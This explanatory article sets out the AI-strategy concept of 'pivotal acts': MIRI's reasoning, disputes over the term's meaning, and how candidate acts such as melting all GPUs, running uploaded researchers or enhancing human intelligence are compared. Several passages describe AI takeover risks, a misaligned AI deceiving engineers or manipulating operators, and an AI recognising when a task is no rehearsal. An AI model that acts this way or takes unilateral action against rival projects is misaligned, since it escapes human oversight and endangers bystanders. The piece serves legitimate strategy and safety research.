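# Pivotal acts in AI strategy: what they are, how a target is chosen, and what changing it costs

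## What problem is a pivotal act meant to solve?

In debates about long-term AI risk, a pivotal act is a deliberate action that greatly raises the chance of a good long-term future. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and responds to the worry that even if somebody builds a powerful AI safely, other people could still build one unsafely. The usual aim is to end the period in which any careless developer could cause a catastrophe, and most writers imagine people doing this with the help of very advanced AI.

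The powerful AI here is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across most kinds of thinking. The leading AI companies openly aim to build it, as MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) points out. Alignment is the work of making such a system reliably do what its developers intend, without catastrophic side effects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a system as aligned if and only if it acts as its users or designers intend. Neither definition requires the intentions to be good. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that a fully aligned AGI would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, so even successful alignment carries a catastrophic risk.

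The acute risk period is the time when some developer could cause a global catastrophe soon after learning to build AGI. *Acute Risk Period*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that has hosted much of this debate, defines the term more broadly to cover every way of destroying civilisation, including nuclear war. Writers on pivotal acts mostly use it to refer to the danger from AI.

One safe AI would not by itself end the period of risk. Daniel Dewey observed in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015) that if every AI project carries some risk of a fast takeoff (a rapid jump in an AI's abilities) that ends in existential catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period. If each project carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, with an illustrative risk of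 5% per project and twenty projects, the chance is about 36%. If the first project reduces its own risk to zero, the chance rises only to about 38%, because the other nineteen projects are as dangerous as before.

Greater care across the whole field would do more. If each project had a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance of surviving twenty projects would be about 82%, though with two hundred it would fall to 13%. These figures assume that the projects' risks are independent, which real ones would not be. If alignment turns out to be easy, it will be easy for most projects, and the survival chance will fall more slowly as projects are added. But Dewey warned that many projects may be unable or unwilling to adopt a robust solution, in which case a careful project's example would not be enough to make the others careful.

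Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives a rough timeline for the same worry. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If all the big developers held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. Building something harmless, such as a sponge in Yudkowsky's example, does not help either, because it doesn't stop anyone else from building an AGI.

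### MIRI's eight steps

In the "Strategic background" section of a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) laid out the reasoning as a chain of steps, each required for the one above it.

1. **Good long-run outcomes.** Humanity works out what the best possible future would be, for all sentient beings, and brings it about. MIRI thought that people could say very little about that future with confidence.
2. **A stable period.** People need time to develop better judgement, and to solve alignment in full for AI that acts on its own.
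3. **An end to the acute risk period.** Nobody can deliberate calmly while a catastrophe might be months away.
4. **A risk-mitigating technology.** Ending the risk takes some new technical power. MIRI saw several plausible candidates and named none.
5. **Development of that technology by task AGI.** A task AGI carries out bounded tasks that its operators set, and does not pursue open-ended goals of its own. MIRI hoped that a project could safely automate a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs, enough to produce the technology in time.
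6. **A minimal aligned AGI.** Developers should build a system with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period.
7. **A capable project that understands its system.** The project needs (7a) a technological lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety, along with the security, leadership and motives that MIRI called operational adequacy. It also needs (7b) a good grasp of which problems each part of the system is solving and how the parts interact.
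8. **Early steering towards AI designs that people can align.** MIRI did not expect most approaches to be alignable afterwards without delays of several years.

The pivotal act is the use of the technology in step 4 to bring about step 3, though the phrase does not appear in the list.

MIRI deliberately built the chain backwards. It started from the outcome it wanted, asked for the most likely way that outcome could come about, then asked the same question about each answer until it reached something people could do today. In 2017 that was step 8, where MIRI aimed its own research. Working backwards exposes gaps that someone reasoning forwards from a piece of safety work may never notice, because the work can be generally useful without leading to anything that ends the danger.

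The steps on the list describe what MIRI would be least surprised to see *if* things went well, but they don't estimate how likely that is. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a follow-up post, explained that the list was not MIRI's organisational plan and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. The most likely single route to success may still be less likely than all the others combined, and MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that the world should put some resources into less probable paths.

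The first three steps come in this order because MIRI expected irreversible decisions about the far future to turn out catastrophically badly if people made them under strong time pressure. Someone who rushes to lock in the best possible future can be wrong about both what it is and how to reach it. So the act that ends the acute risk period only has to remove the time pressure, which is a much smaller task for an early AGI than settling what humanity should do with the next billion years.

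The alternative is to directly build what people in this debate call a sovereign, an AI that pursues the good of humanity on its own authority. A commenter under *Two clarifications* complained that MIRI had moved from that one-step plan to a two-step one without properly explaining why. The haste argument is at least part of an explanation, but it leaves out the harm of waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people are dying in the meantime and that AI far beyond human ability might change their prospects. A long stable period is a real loss for someone who is old or gravely ill.

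### What "minimal aligned" means

The "minimal aligned AGI" in step 6 is minimal in its capabilities. Some readers misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do the least alignment work they could get away with and then deploy at once. *Two clarifications* says developers should make alignment their top priority, work very hard to over-engineer the system for safety, and *in addition* give it no more ability than the job requires. Each extra capability must also be aligned and adds more points of failure.

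Keeping the system weak is no substitute for making it safe. A good plan should work, or fail safely, even if the system turns out to be a lot smarter than its builders intended. One commenter asked about a project that knows of an unsolved flaw and runs its AI only at a scale where the flaw should not appear. The reply was that a project relying heavily on this with its first AGI is probably in a really bad state. A system that never searches for solutions its operators do not want is better than one that searches for them and fails because the operators gave it too little hardware.

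### Where the term came from

Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, dates the page that defines the term, Arbital's *Pivotal act*, to 2015. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them on alignment. Raemon began to hear people discuss the idea only in 2020, and saw it spread quickly after MIRI released the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2021), a series of chat logs in which Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about pivotal acts at length. The wider dispute began in 2022, when *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, argued against the idea that an AI lab should plan to shut down its rivals. That June, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argued that somebody must carry out a pivotal act, and Raemon complained that people were stretching the term to cover anything that delayed AGI by a few years. LessWrong's index of posts on the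 subject, *Pivotal Acts*, includes posts from as late as 2025.

### What the chain takes for granted

The chain needs several things to be true of the world, and people who know the argument well disagree about them.

The case for a pivotal act assumes that AGI is dangerous by default, so that a developer who takes only ordinary care will probably build something disastrous. According to *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that current training methods seem highly prone to producing agents with the wrong aims, and that no one can say with certainty how an AI would act in situations unlike its training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who often disagrees with Yudkowsky,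 partly agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), granting that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, he sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the odds of things going well at about 50%, even if humanity stays reckless. The gap between MIRI's figure and Karnofsky's matters less to the chain of argument than it might seem, because Dewey's curve falls steeply at risks far lower than either.

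A more serious objection is that the risk per project may fall as AI improves, even if nobody carries out a pivotal act. A commenter under Raemon's post expected developers to care increasingly about alignment because aligned systems perform better and alignment tools help in designing competitive products. The commenter did not claim that these incentives would be enough for safety.

The chain also assumes that the ability to build AGI spreads. If one project could keep it secret forever, that project's own caution would be enough, but hardly anyone in the debate expects this. Even Critch agrees that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually, though he would say that "the world allows" them to run, whereas people who make the usual argument blame the first group to reach AGI. The timetable is more open to dispute. In July 2026 the AI Futures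 Project, a research nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project's researchers think people cannot prevent the technology but can slow it until the world is ready. Yudkowsky's figures of two years and five rivals apply to a world without such a slowdown.

Step 5 depends on a less discussed assumption. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period. The commenter who asked about sovereigns guessed at two other candidates, human intelligence enhancement and whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). If either came first, step 5 and everything after it would need rewriting, though the steps before it would still hold.

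Most of the disagreement is about whether governments and companies will coordinate to stop dangerous projects by ordinary means. The case for a pivotal act is strongest if they will not. In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky predicted that governments would not prepare for AI's future effects, coordinate around them or deal with them competently. Christiano saw a good chance of a totally unproductive response even if everyone agreed about the danger. Critch, the main doubter of this pessimism, argues that before a company gets to AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. Dewey had earlier listed international coordination as one of four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the risk period, along with a sovereign AI, an AI-empowered project, and some other decisive technological advantage.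 MIRI has changed course since 2017, and by the time of *The Problem* it held that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe.

Karnofsky disagrees in a different way. He told Wiblin that he strongly rejects the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would like to slow down but feels forced to keep up with the rest. If he is right, offering developers a way to slow down together will not be enough, because some of them do not want to.

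In 2026, however, the companies publicly called for restraint. In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for the race to slow (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, with other forces still pushing for acceleration. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked the labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They conceded that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). These statements do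 not refute Yudkowsky, because they are requests for an agreement and his prediction concerned governments. If the companies mean what they say, though, they look much like the developers in the prisoner's dilemma, willing to slow down if the others do.

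## What counts as a pivotal act, and what does not?

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Nobody can measure an effect that far ahead, so he also describes them more practically as acts that upset the gameboard, either by securing a win or by drastically raising the probability of one. A win means that life from Earth achieves most of the value it could have.

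### Why Yudkowsky wanted the meaning kept narrow

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term. People guard a term when they expect pressure to stretch its meaning, and they ask others to apply it only to things that clearly fit. Another Arbital page, *guarded definition*, illustrates this with an argument about natural selection. Alice argues that people are part of nature, so shoppers choosing food in a supermarket are an example of natural selection, and an evolutionary biology programme should fund her study of them. Bob's group switches to "ecologically natural selection" for birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then argues that the new phrase covers supermarkets too, Bob's group has no term left for what it studies. The page describes stretching the replacement phrase as extremely discourteous.

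Yudkowsky worried about how money for AI safety research would be spent. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". Making something safe when it is smarter than its makers is a frightening problem, and a researcher could spend years on it without any progress. The researcher does know how to finish a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles, or on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. So the researcher argues that the truck driver paper is relevant because unemployment slows economic growth, which makes countries more hostile to each other and an AI arms race harder to prevent.

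None of those steps is absurd, and the paper might have some tiny effect on the far future. Yudkowsky calls the argument a bait and switch because it starts with a danger to the entire future and ends with a problem that hardly affects it. If funders accept arguments like this, they end up paying for standard research that academics would have done anyway. He concedes that the guarded term would be unnecessary if people could reliably estimate how much each project changes the odds. Because they can't, he sorts projects by kind.

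Some readers dispute that an author can reserve a word like this. In the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, by Raymond Arnold (who posts as Raemon), one reader described giving up on the Arbital page partway through. The reader had never heard of guarded terms and doubted that their inventors could declare other people rude for ignoring them. The reader also guessed that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the page reports were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Another commenter blamed the term itself, saying that "pivotal act" sounds like a journalist's phrase and invites exaggeration, and that a dull term like "gigayear benefit" would have needed less guarding. Arnold mostly agreed that people who coin jargon should choose words that keep their meaning in ordinary conversation.

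These complaints about etiquette are fair, but they do not undermine the reason for the distinction. The argument for funding the trucking paper would be just as weak if nobody had coined a term for what it leaves out.

### The change of November 2021

Arbital originally defined "pivotal" more broadly, to cover anything that decided the future for good or ill, and its list of pivotal events began with an unaligned AI taking over the universe. Rob Bensinger of MIRI found this confusing. People who asked how hard pivotal acts are wanted to know about saving the world, but the definition also covered destroying it, which seemed to him drastically easier.

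On 16 November 2021, one day after the first long exchange between Yudkowsky and Ngo listed in *Pivotal Acts* went up on LessWrong, Bensinger edited the page with Yudkowsky's agreement to make pivotal acts good by definition. The bad events are called existential catastrophes, and "astronomically significant event" covers both. Yudkowsky is just as strict about what counts as an existential catastrophe. If self-driving cars malfunctioned all at once and ran over pedestrians in many cities, that would not count, because humanity would recover.

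The edit also removed a less noticeable clause, which included events that changed the conditions under which people would later win or lose. An event that changes those conditions without improving the odds therefore no longer qualifies.

### Applying the definition

Yudkowsky's examples, and his comments on them, amount to three tests:

1. The act has a very large effect on the chance of a good long-term future. An effect above zero is not enough.
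2. The act changes the rules of the game, so that the best strategy afterwards is very different from the best strategy before.
3. The act works directly. It is not one small input into a large pool, such as mathematical knowledge or goodwill between nations, that has many other inputs.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that only proves theorems. In a dialogue, Alice and Bob do not trust their oracle (an AI that only answers questions), so they keep adding restrictions until it can only output proofs of theorems chosen in advance, written in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A program checks each proof and then throws it away, so the oracle cannot pass a message to a human reader. People learn only that the theorem is provable. But nobody has an obvious way to save the world with this oracle. Someone could argue that it would advance mathematics and that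 mathematics helps alignment research, but that argument fails the third test. Yudkowsky says MIRI would reclassify the oracle as a high priority if a reader thought of a clever use that opened a direct path to winning.

His list of events that do not count includes proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had found a proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that it takes up roughly 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero observes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that people now know the hypothesis is true without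 knowing how or why. The users of Yudkowsky's oracle would be in a similar position. The proof was historic for mathematics, but it did not make AI any safer to build, and ten days later OpenAI's leaders were asking for the limits on superintelligence that Constantin reported.

Curing cancer would be wonderful, but it fails the tests for the same reason, because AI developers would still face the same problem afterwards. Yudkowsky also rules out making a billion dollars on the stock market, and a very expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points but does not work reliably on people who are already very clever.

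Uploading fifty researchers would count as a pivotal act. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that its builders have barred from modelling human minds in much detail, but that can design and build molecular machinery. On instruction, it builds a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The operators then use the device to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, so a century of thinking would take less than four days.

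The uploaded researchers would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail, so the act does not settle the outcome. But it would change their situation greatly, because without it the same fifty people would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, with little time to check their work. It also passes the third test, since no uploads would otherwise exist. Yudkowsky thinks the extra time could plausibly make the whole difference between an AI that achieves nearly all possible value and one that achieves almost none.

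He treats two cases as borderline without explaining why. One is a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. It would certainly change the strategic situation, but how much it helped would depend on how well the monitoring worked, how long the government lasted and what people did in the meantime. The other is a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120. He does count enhancement as pivotal if it makes the best enhanced people significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. The gene therapy is probably only borderline because it would raise the minimum level of intelligence but not the maximum. Alignment research would gain many capable recruits, but none abler than the people it could already draw on.

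### The deck of cards

None of this specifies how large a "very large" effect has to be. Yudkowsky gives some figures in a comparison with a deck of cards. The red aces are good superintelligences and the black aces are bad ones. Most of the other cards are other things people make with AI, such as chess programs and trading systems. The dealer keeps turning over cards until reaching an ace or another card that stops the deal.

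He uses the deck to answer people who say companies will build voice assistants rather than general AI because consumers want voice assistants. They may be right that voice assistants will come first. But a voice assistant is not an ace, and turning it over does not remove any aces from the deck.

Special cards can illustrate which acts count as pivotal. A joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing would be astronomically significant, but not necessarily good, since it would also rule out the red aces. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game continues. Yudkowsky hopes the uploaded researchers would achieve this. Everyone should be very glad to see a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, but Yudkowsky would not call it pivotal. He also would not count a card that makes the dealer 1% slower, since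 it delays the first ace without affecting its colour.

Raising the probability of a good outcome from 10% to 90% changes the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold improvement. Raising it from 50% to 51% improves the odds by a factor of only about 1.04. If such small improvements multiplied together, about 110 of them would equal the large one. Yudkowsky does not say how large an improvement between these two an act must produce to count as pivotal, or what to call a world in which people make 110 of the small improvements.

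### Three meanings in circulation

Alongside Yudkowsky's definition, people now use the term for anything that stops rival AI projects and for anything that delays AGI.

Critics commonly use the term in the stopping sense. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch summarised what he called the pivotal act philosophy as using safe AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project. He was describing views he had heard from others, at least a dozen of whom told him they were serious. But a reader who learned the term from his post would not guess that uploading some researchers could also count.

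Johannes Mayer (2023) argues in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* that a pivotal act need not mean using AGI to take over the world. An international institution that regulated AI effectively enough would count. So would eating ten bananas in a minute, if that somehow kept misaligned AGI from ever being deployed. His more serious example is an article so clear and widely shared that everyone who might build a misaligned AGI by accident reads it and becomes practically unable to do so. Control would then be spread across the readers' brains, with no central authority. Mayer still accepts that preventing misaligned AGI takes a great deal of control over the world, whoever holds it, so people who associate the term with takeover have some basis for doing so.

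AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?* gives the delaying sense of the term. It says a pivotal act typically means a unilateral action with powerful AI that aims to reduce existential risk, usually by significantly delaying AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. It adds that a human attack on a single AI lab might qualify in typical use, but not under Yudkowsky's definition, because he meant acts that involve powerful AI. This explanation does not fit Arbital's list very well, since the list has an entry for human intelligence enhancement separate from the things a task AGI could do. A simpler reason the attack would not count is that all the other labs would carry on.

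The three meanings give different answers about the same events:

| Event | Yudkowsky's definition | Anything that stops rivals | Anything that delays AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading fifty researchers and running them very fast | Yes | No | No |
| Halting all other projects for as long as alignment takes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halting all other projects for ten years, with no plan for the time | No | Yes | Yes |
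| Putting one lab out of action | No | No | Yes |

Arnold was referring to the last column when he complained about people stretching the term. He thought most people had picked up the term from context without reading the definition.

Bensinger replied that a delay of a few years or decades can be pivotal if somebody pairs it with a way of using the extra time to secure a good long-term outcome. For example, six years is enough if a second plan is sure to succeed provided humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. Without a second plan, the delay has to last until alignment is fully solved. Bensinger preferred these open-ended acts because people who assume they will manage something very new within a fixed number of years are often disappointed. Arnold answered that the people he had in mind were definitely not pairing their delays with anything, and that they seemed unaware of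 the requirement until he pointed it out to them in person.

A similar point came up in the comments on Mayer's post. One commenter described an AI that destroys the world's advanced AI chips and then shuts itself down as the standard example of a pivotal act. Another replied that this would not count, because people would build more chips. The halt in AI development would have to last until the world reached some better situation, and somebody would have to deal with all the people trying to end it.

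Another commenter disliked the word "act" because it implies that one action must remove the risk, when many actions by people and AI systems might do it gradually. Mayer answered that anyone can give a whole sequence of steps a single name, as with "upload a human", and that a plan spread over many years would count if it saved the world with very high probability. This answers the objection, but it makes the category much wider than most people expect. Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, takes a pivotal act to be a single, large, world-changing act, and contrasts it with a process that many institutions share. On Mayer's reading, a shared process that worked would also be a pivotal act.

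Mayer also notes that whether a plan is pivotal depends on what it would actually do, which the planner can misjudge. So anyone who calls a proposal a pivotal act is predicting that it would work.

### Is the category a mistake?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in a comment on Arnold's post that people would do better to stop using the term "pivotal act" than to use it correctly. He thought it imposed an artificial break on a continuous range of actions and nudged people towards heroics, which are usually not what makes a complex system safe. Engineers protect a nuclear power plant by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure does not lead to the next. Heroics can matter, as when firefighters bring emergency cooling to a failing reactor, but most of the plant's safety comes from other measures. Kulveit believes the same is true of AI.

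He called the search for a pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. As a test, he challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. He also complained that one sharp distinction leads to others, until most questions of degree have become yes-or-no questions. Once people have separated pivotal acts from the rest, they separate strong AI systems, which can perform such acts, from weak ones, which cannot. Then they separate safety tools that help with strong systems from tools that help only with weak ones.

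Bensinger replied that Kulveit was relying on generalities about complex events and ignoring almost everything people know about AGI in particular. Those generalities alone can't show whether AGI is an exception. He found the lack of historical examples unconvincing for a similar reason, since AGI is new and its effects need not be as mild as those of earlier technologies. In his view, AGI destroys the world by default, and no smooth process leads from 2022 to a wonderful future without major deliberate actions. He also denied that looking for a pivotal act makes the problem harder, arguing that thinking through a concrete sequence of events only makes it easier to see how hard the problem already was.

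Kulveit thought this conflated two claims. He found it highly implausible that no smooth path to safety exists, but plausible that such paths exist and humanity will not follow one without significant deliberate effort. On the kind of path he had in mind, commercial and cultural pressures become strong enough to steer developers towards safety, and nobody living through it could point to a decisive event.

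Kulveit is right that the break between desirable and pivotal is artificial. The card comparison has no natural boundary between them, and Yudkowsky himself would give up the category if he had reliable numbers. But this does not show that enough small improvements are available, and the power plant is a poor guide to whether they are. A plant has one operator, who can add layers of defence throughout. AGI could come from any of several rival projects, and the layers at a careful project do nothing to contain a careless one. Layered safety would need someone able to impose it on every project, and Yudkowsky already counts a government with that much reach as a borderline case.

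Bensinger shows that neither history nor general wisdom about complex systems can settle the question. His claim that AGI is the exception depends instead on his premise that AGI destroys the world by default. Someone with Karnofsky's more hopeful view of the odds has much less reason to insist on a decisive act.

They disagree less about what to ask of a plan. Kulveit accepted that it is worth asking what safe outcome a plan is supposed to lead to, but still believed that small changes can add up to one. Arnold worried that many plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them. He thought it plausible that a plan doesn't have to end that period by itself, as long as it belongs to a set of plans that could.

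## How is a target act chosen?

Several very different acts would count as pivotal if they worked, so a project that accepts the idea still has to choose one to build towards, which is called its target act. Bensinger has said he would recommend that the groups building the most advanced AI consider the actions that would be enough to end the acute risk period, and aim for the one they believe is easiest to align.

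This rule excludes any act that is insufficient, however safe it is, and gives no credit for more power than necessary. Of the acts that remain, the target is the one for which it is least difficult to build an AI that will carry it out as intended. Nobody can measure this difficulty, and most disagreements about targets come from different guesses about it.

Yudkowsky gave his reason for the threshold in a conversation with Ngo in September 2021. In his best case, only a very few developers have AGI for three months to two years, and one of them has to end the danger in that time. He said that if people could do this without superintelligence, they could do it now, but he knew of no act that would let them.

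One reader doubted that Bensinger was advising the right people. A pivotal act takes a lot of good judgement, and the reader thought the developers of frontier AI had already shown bad judgement by developing it.

### The minimality principle

The idea behind "easiest to align" comes from Arbital's *Minimality principle*, also known as the "Principle of Least Everything". Making the first sufficiently advanced AI slightly more powerful also makes it slightly more dangerous. So the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the AGIs built soon after it from destroying the world six months later.

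On Arbital, the "least dangerous" act is the one that requires the least dangerous cognition, where dangerous cognition means the kinds of thinking that would make a misaligned AI especially harmful. Most planners would instead count the steps that look risky from outside, such as breaking things or putting people in harm's way. The difference matters because a misaligned AI would do whatever it decided to with the abilities that the plan required, instead of following the plan. A dramatic act that only requires skill at designing one machine may therefore be a better target than a quiet one that requires the AI to understand its operators well enough to manipulate them.

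The principle also applies to the AI's individual thoughts. Arbital's example is an AGI that asks how to achieve an end "using strategies from across every possible domain". An AI that searches this widely could answer an engineering question with a plan for deceiving an engineer. Arbital does not rule out wide searches, because some tasks may need them. It suggests that the AI should search within one domain for routine operations, and that for each wider search it should need permission and wait for its operators to validate the results. The same principle leads to Task AGI and to mild optimisation, which is the attempt to design AIs that pursue a goal no harder than the job requires.

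Yudkowsky doubts that a developer can leave out the dangerous abilities by training the AI on nothing but its task, because he thinks different tasks have too much in common. A system that drives red cars very well can also drive blue ones, because the skill is the same. He thinks proving theorems, chipping handaxes and manipulating people also share more than they seem to. He expected the first usable alignment solution to be about 98% staying away from dangerous topics and 2% thinking about one such topic without coming up with a strategy that kills everybody.

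### The criteria and their conflicts

MIRI's writers and their critics judge candidate acts on seven points:

1. Sufficiency: whether the act would end the acute risk period.
2. Dangerous cognition: what the AI has to think about to carry out the act.
3. Details: how many separate things the AI has to get right.
4. Checking: whether people can tell beforehand that the plan is good.
5. Reversibility: whether people can undo the act if it turns out to be a mistake.
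6. Harm to bystanders.
7. Political acceptability.

Dangerous cognition, details and checking all affect how hard the AI is to align, so Bensinger's rule includes them. The rule doesn't cover reversibility, bystanders or politics, although he prefers less destructive acts when he compares examples.

Checking may be the hardest of these to satisfy. Nate Soares of MIRI asked what could make somebody even 50% confident, just before launching an AGI, that it would end the acute risk period in a good way. He considered three possible grounds for that confidence. First, the operators might have reviewed the AI's plan. But the plan could be a huge string of instructions for building a machine, and nobody could confirm that the machine would do only what it was supposed to. A plan that starts with experiments can't be fully reviewed in advance, because its later steps depend on the results. Second,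 the operators might understand the AI's thinking. Soares considered this the least hopeless option, though developers train AIs without knowing much about what goes on inside them. Third, the AI might have done many similar tasks before. But he knew of no pivotal act that could be rehearsed safely, and he expected an AI capable of one to notice when a task was not a rehearsal.

His pessimism depends on his stated assumption that early AGI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He could not picture a smoother transition, and he asked people who expected one to describe it. If they are right, developers will have more chances to learn from less-than-pivotal acts.

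The criteria can conflict. A halt to AI development will probably not last if people can easily undo it, but if they cannot, they are stuck with it even if it was a mistake. Gentler acts are also harder to align. One LessWrong commenter imagined telling an AGI to provide the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, with as little disruption to the world order as possible, and to interpret all of this as its user intended. To do this, the AI would need a detailed understanding of politics, other AI projects and the person giving the order.

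Requiring the act to be sufficient can have the same effect. Another commenter argued that whoever destroyed the world's AI chips would also have to take over governments, or win them over, to keep society from collapsing. An AGI that could do that safely might be about as hard to build as one that people could trust with everything, and a limited act was meant to avoid the need for the latter.

A weak act has its own dangers. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a LessWrong post, argues that if AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI will have to use conventional methods against rival projects. The attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war. Using an AI with less dangerous abilities may then put bystanders at greater risk.

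### Comparing the main candidates

Four candidates come up often. Nobody has scored them formally, and several entries in the table are rough judgements.

| | Disabling AI chips | Whole brain emulation | Enhancing human intelligence | AI that does alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only if nobody can replace the chips | Only if the uploads solve alignment or keep rivals in check | Only if the enhanced people do so, in time | Only if the results are right and all developers use them |
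| Dangerous cognition | Advanced engineering for the open world | Advanced engineering in a laboratory | None, if people develop the technology without AGI | Reasoning about AI design and human psychology |
| Details | Very many | Many, mostly about brains and scanners | Many, but doctors can learn from each patient | Unknown |
| Checking | Very hard | Partly possible, by comparing an upload with the original person | Possible through trials | Easy for measurable problems, hard for the rest |
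| Reversibility | People can rebuild chips, but not undo the other damage | Low once many fast uploads exist | Low for each patient, but the programme can stop | High for a paper, low for an AI released because of it |
| Harm to bystanders | Severe | Small at first | Small | None directly, but catastrophic if a wrong result leads to the release of a misaligned AI |
| Political acceptability | Very low | Untested | Moderate, since medical implants already have investors | High, since AI companies already do it |

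In the best-known candidate, which Yudkowsky described but does not recommend, an AGI builds tiny self-copying machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the kind of chip that runs most advanced AI. He uses the example to show how powerful an act has to be. It also shows how far he thinks any sufficient act lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that mainstream politics treats as acceptable. By his own rule it is a poor target, because machines in the open world would run into countless complications and the AI would have to handle them all correctly. He said he had a different act in mind, easier to align but also outside the Overton window, and he did not name it. This lets him assure shocked listeners that he does not plan to melt GPUs, but nobody else can check whether the act he prefers is easier to align.

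Melting GPUs might not be enough. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that AI can also run on ordinary processors, though more slowly. An act that destroyed those too would leave the world with almost no computers, and the commenter guessed that billions of people would die.

Bensinger prefers a version of whole brain emulation. An AGI would build the technology, and its operators would run thousands of very fast copies of their best thinkers. In Arbital's version, the copies use their extra time to solve alignment. In Bensinger's, they could also monitor AGI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a large scale.

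Uploading people requires relatively little dangerous cognition from the AI, because the AI only has to do the engineering. To design a brain scanner, it would need to know a great deal about neurons, but it wouldn't have to predict what the scanned person would think or say. The uploads would supply the understanding of people and politics. The operators would have to trust the uploads, who would be far more powerful than anyone else alive. A copy with a small fault might also pass every test and go wrong only after running for a long time at high speed.

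Enhancing human intelligence could avoid AGI altogether. In May 2026 a writer on LessWrong argued for doing this with brain-computer interfaces, implants that exchange signals with the brain. The writer agrees with Yudkowsky that no existing approach to alignment will work for superintelligence, but suggests that someone three to six standard deviations beyond today's most capable people might negotiate a pause in AI development or find a mathematical account of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

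The hardware does not exist. The writer estimates that the implant needs a few hundred million connections, while the device made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, has about a thousand electrodes. The implant would also need optical fibres, an outside power supply and probably a cooling system, with cables and pipes coming out of the patient's head. The writer would be very surprised if American regulators approved it.

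One proposed use is to let people share thoughts through a translating computer. The writer gives a group of ten about a 30% chance of managing a pivotal act if somebody solves the hardware problems. The evidence is thin. The writer cited a study as showing that a computer can read what someone is about to say, with 45% accuracy for upcoming speech and 68% for speech as it happened. A commenter pointed out that the 68% came from picking one of ten short phrases, and the writer admitted misreading the study. Even perfect decoding would not show that a computer can make the thinker cleverer.

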